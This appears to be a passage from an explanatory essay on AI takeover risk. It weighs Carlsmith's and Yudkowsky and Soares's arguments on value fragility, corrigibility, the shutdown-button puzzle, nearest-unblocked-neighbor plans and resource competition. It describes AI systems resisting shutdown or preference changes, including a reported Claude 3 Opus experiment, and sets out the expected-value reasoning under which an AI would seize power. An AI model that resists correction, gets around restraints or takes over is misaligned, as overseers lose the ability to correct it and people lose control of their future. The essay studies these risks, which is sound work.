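The other two questions concern the AI's incentives, which Carlsmith divides into five factors: how much the AI likes the best future it can get without taking over, how much better it expects its own rule to be, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to take over, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it would dislike failing.

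If takeover is very easy and there are many ways to do it, most of the AI's reasons not to attempt it no longer apply, because failure is unlikely and the AI can choose a route it doesn't object to. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and a future run by people at 99. If success is certain, it still gains a point by taking over. Carlsmith therefore thinks the argument doesn't need value fragility, since it applies even to an AI that likes our future almost as much as its own.

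The same reasoning applies even to an AI with perfect values, which might take over to do good. Yudkowsky has described one approach to alignment, though not the one he recommends, in which an AI wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and runs the future without letting humans stop it. An AI could still refuse to take over if it objected to the takeover itself, for example because it valued fairness or legitimacy.

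When takeover is hard, fragility matters again, because it affects how much an AI values a future that people control. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values our future at 99, it should leave us alone even with a 95 percent chance of success, since the attempt is worth only 95. But if extreme optimization for slightly different values produces worthless futures, the AI may value a future that people optimize at only 5. It should then attempt a takeover even with a 10 percent chance of success, since the attempt is worth 10.

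So the easy case depends on hard maximization, not on fragility. Only an agent that insists on even slightly better options would seize the world to go from 99 points to 100. An agent content with 99 has much less reason to. In the hard case the gain is large, so an agent that maximizes less strictly might do it too. But the gain is large only if people would otherwise optimize the future so intensely that the AI got almost nothing it wanted.

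That gives people some influence over the incentive. Carlsmith suggests sharing power with AI systems and making credible commitments to treat them decently. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed training AI to be very averse to risk, paying it for its work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with it. A risk-averse AI might choose a guaranteed 30 units of value over a 60 percent chance of 100. These measures don't help much if the AI is sure to succeed and wants everything.

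### An AI that doesn't have to be trusted with the universe

In his later essay, Carlsmith responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he reconstructs it, the book argues that current training will give AI a tangle of strange drives, that the world that best satisfied those drives would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world. Carlsmith considers the strange drives plausible, and he accepts for the sake of argument that optimizing a slightly wrong long-term goal extremely hard would leave almost nothing of value.

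He answers that safe AI doesn't need long-term goals we would be happy to see optimized that hard. An AI needs such goals if it is going to rule the universe, but we could aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. The motives that matter for this are mostly about actions. For example, someone who refuses to lie will refuse now, even if that predictably leads them to tell five lies later. They rule out dishonest options and choose among the rest for other reasons, rather than trying to minimize the number of lies in the world or find the most honest action possible.

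Carlsmith expects a restraint of this kind to tolerate errors better than a goal does. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI will sometimes allow a lie or reject a true statement. That could be harmless in every situation it actually meets, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases. Even an AI that wanted to be as schmonest as possible wouldn't automatically have a reason to take over the world.

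He has seen arguments that value is fragile, but none showing that *corrigibility* is. He uses that term loosely to mean that an AI follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown, even though its values are imperfect. Such an argument would have to show that a small change in an AI's motives probably leads to a dangerous grab for power rather than just odd behaviour.

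Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that at least one of an AI's many drives will probably be impossible to satisfy, so the AI will always want more. Carlsmith replies that the AI's other motives might still outweigh that drive, especially if taking over is difficult. He takes more seriously the possibility that people will deliberately give AI long-term goals. A company may well want an AI to make money over ten years. But that goal is far more limited than optimizing every galaxy forever, and the AI might pursue it only because the company told it to.

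### Would the restraint hold?

Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that capable AI will tend to get around restraints of this kind. In a supplement to their book, excerpted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, they argue that solving difficult problems means finding clever ways past obstacles, and that a safeguard is one more obstacle to an AI with a goal. The same thinking that lets an AI invent a new technology can also let it find a plan that its developers forgot to forbid.

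Yudkowsky and Soares learned how hard this is from a puzzle about a shutdown button. An AI should follow instructions until somebody presses the button, then shut down cleanly. An obvious design gives it one score for following instructions if the button hasn't been pressed and another for shutting down if it has. If the AI expects 10 points from working and 6 from shutting down, it will try to stop people from pressing the button. If the numbers are reversed, it will try to scare them into pressing it. Developers can rescale the scores so that both are 10. But if the AI then suffers a setback and expects only 4 points from working, it has an incentive to get the button pressed. Yudkowsky and Soares ran workshops on this with mathematicians, and nobody found a good solution.

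The puzzle is strong evidence about agents that maximize a utility function, but Carlsmith thinks that assuming agents do this has narrowed the research. He thinks corrigibility will probably work more like a refusal to do certain things than like a score to maximize. Several readers of the supplement also objected to treating all capable agents as utility maximizers.

The point about getting round obstacles doesn't depend on that assumption. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 plans for some task involve seizing power, and all of them score higher than the rest. If the AI's restraint rejects 99 percent of these, ten get through. An AI that compares every remaining plan will always pick one of those ten, while one that draws ten of the remaining plans at random and takes the best will do so only about 1 percent of the time. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which researchers call the "nearest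 unblocked neighbor". His proposal therefore works best for an AI that doesn't search very hard, but Shah's objection that useful plans require strong selection limits how far developers can rely on limited search.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it was a mistake to have restraints that conflict with the AI's main goal, and preferred to make that goal something like keeping people in control. This would remove the conflict, but developers would then have to get that goal right.

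Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that tests can settle the matter. Suppose you test whether your colleague Bob would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of your town. He may behave well because the townspeople can still stop him. An AI that can't take over is in a similar position, and its makers have to predict how it will behave once it can.

Evidence from current models is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, as they would have predicted. A critic cited a follow-up study in which some similarly capable models didn't resist, which suggests that intelligence alone doesn't produce resistance. Another reader answered that models often recognize such tests as fake, so neither result shows what they would do with a real opportunity.

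### Enough optimization to do harm

AI can also do great harm without searching hard or taking over. Suppose AI systems run much of the economy and government, and their slightly wrong aims destroy 1 percent of what people value each year. At that compound rate, about 37 percent would be left after a century, and less than 1 percent after 500 years. If people noticed and repaired the damage every ten years, the loss would stay at about 10 percent or less. The long-run result therefore depends on whether people correct the damage, as Grace argued, and only a little on how hard any one system optimizes.

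Rare errors become common when a model has many copies. If a million copies each make one decision a day, and one decision in a million goes seriously wrong, there will be about one serious error a day. Society can live with that if the errors are local and easy to repair. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so a situation that fools one copy may fool all of them at once, which is less likely with a million human workers.

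Competition for resources doesn't require a maximizer. A farmer who wants a decent harvest may clear a forest without comparing every possible use of the land. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

An AI that cares about people a little might still not leave them alone. *But why would the AI kill us?* compares people to horses, which survived the loss of their economic use because some people enjoy having them around. On that view, an AI will spare us if it prefers us to whatever else it could make from the same matter. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that "caring about us in the right way is a narrow target". An AI might want something like people around but care little whether they were free.

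This is probably the most serious danger that remains without hard maximization. But it requires an AI that can take what people need and wants a lot of it. Carlsmith notes that some AIs might get 99 percent of what they want with a small amount of resources, and they would have little reason to compete with us for the rest.

Dividing power among many AIs might not help. If one wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they could share the universe and leave nothing for anyone else. Many people feel that a balance of power would make the future better even for those who held none of that power. Carlsmith shares some of that intuition but hasn't found a convincing argument for it.

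The table below shows which conclusions depend on each of the four assumptions in the classic picture. "Partly" means a weaker version of the assumption is enough.

| Conclusion | One evaluator | It stays fixed | Very wide search | Takes the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score that is accurate on average but badly wrong somewhere ruins the future | Partly: no other motive blocks the plan | Partly: until one irreversible choice | Yes | Yes, or nearly |
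| AI takes over for a small gain when it is easy | Partly: no other motive outweighs the goal | Partly: long enough to use the power | Partly: enough to get round its restraints | Yes |
| AI takes over for a large gain despite the risk of failing | Partly: no other motive outweighs the goal | Partly: long enough to use the power | Partly: enough to find a workable route | No |
| AI takes resources that people need | No | No | No | No |
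| Small errors add up to a large loss | No | Partly: people don't correct the errors in time | No | No |
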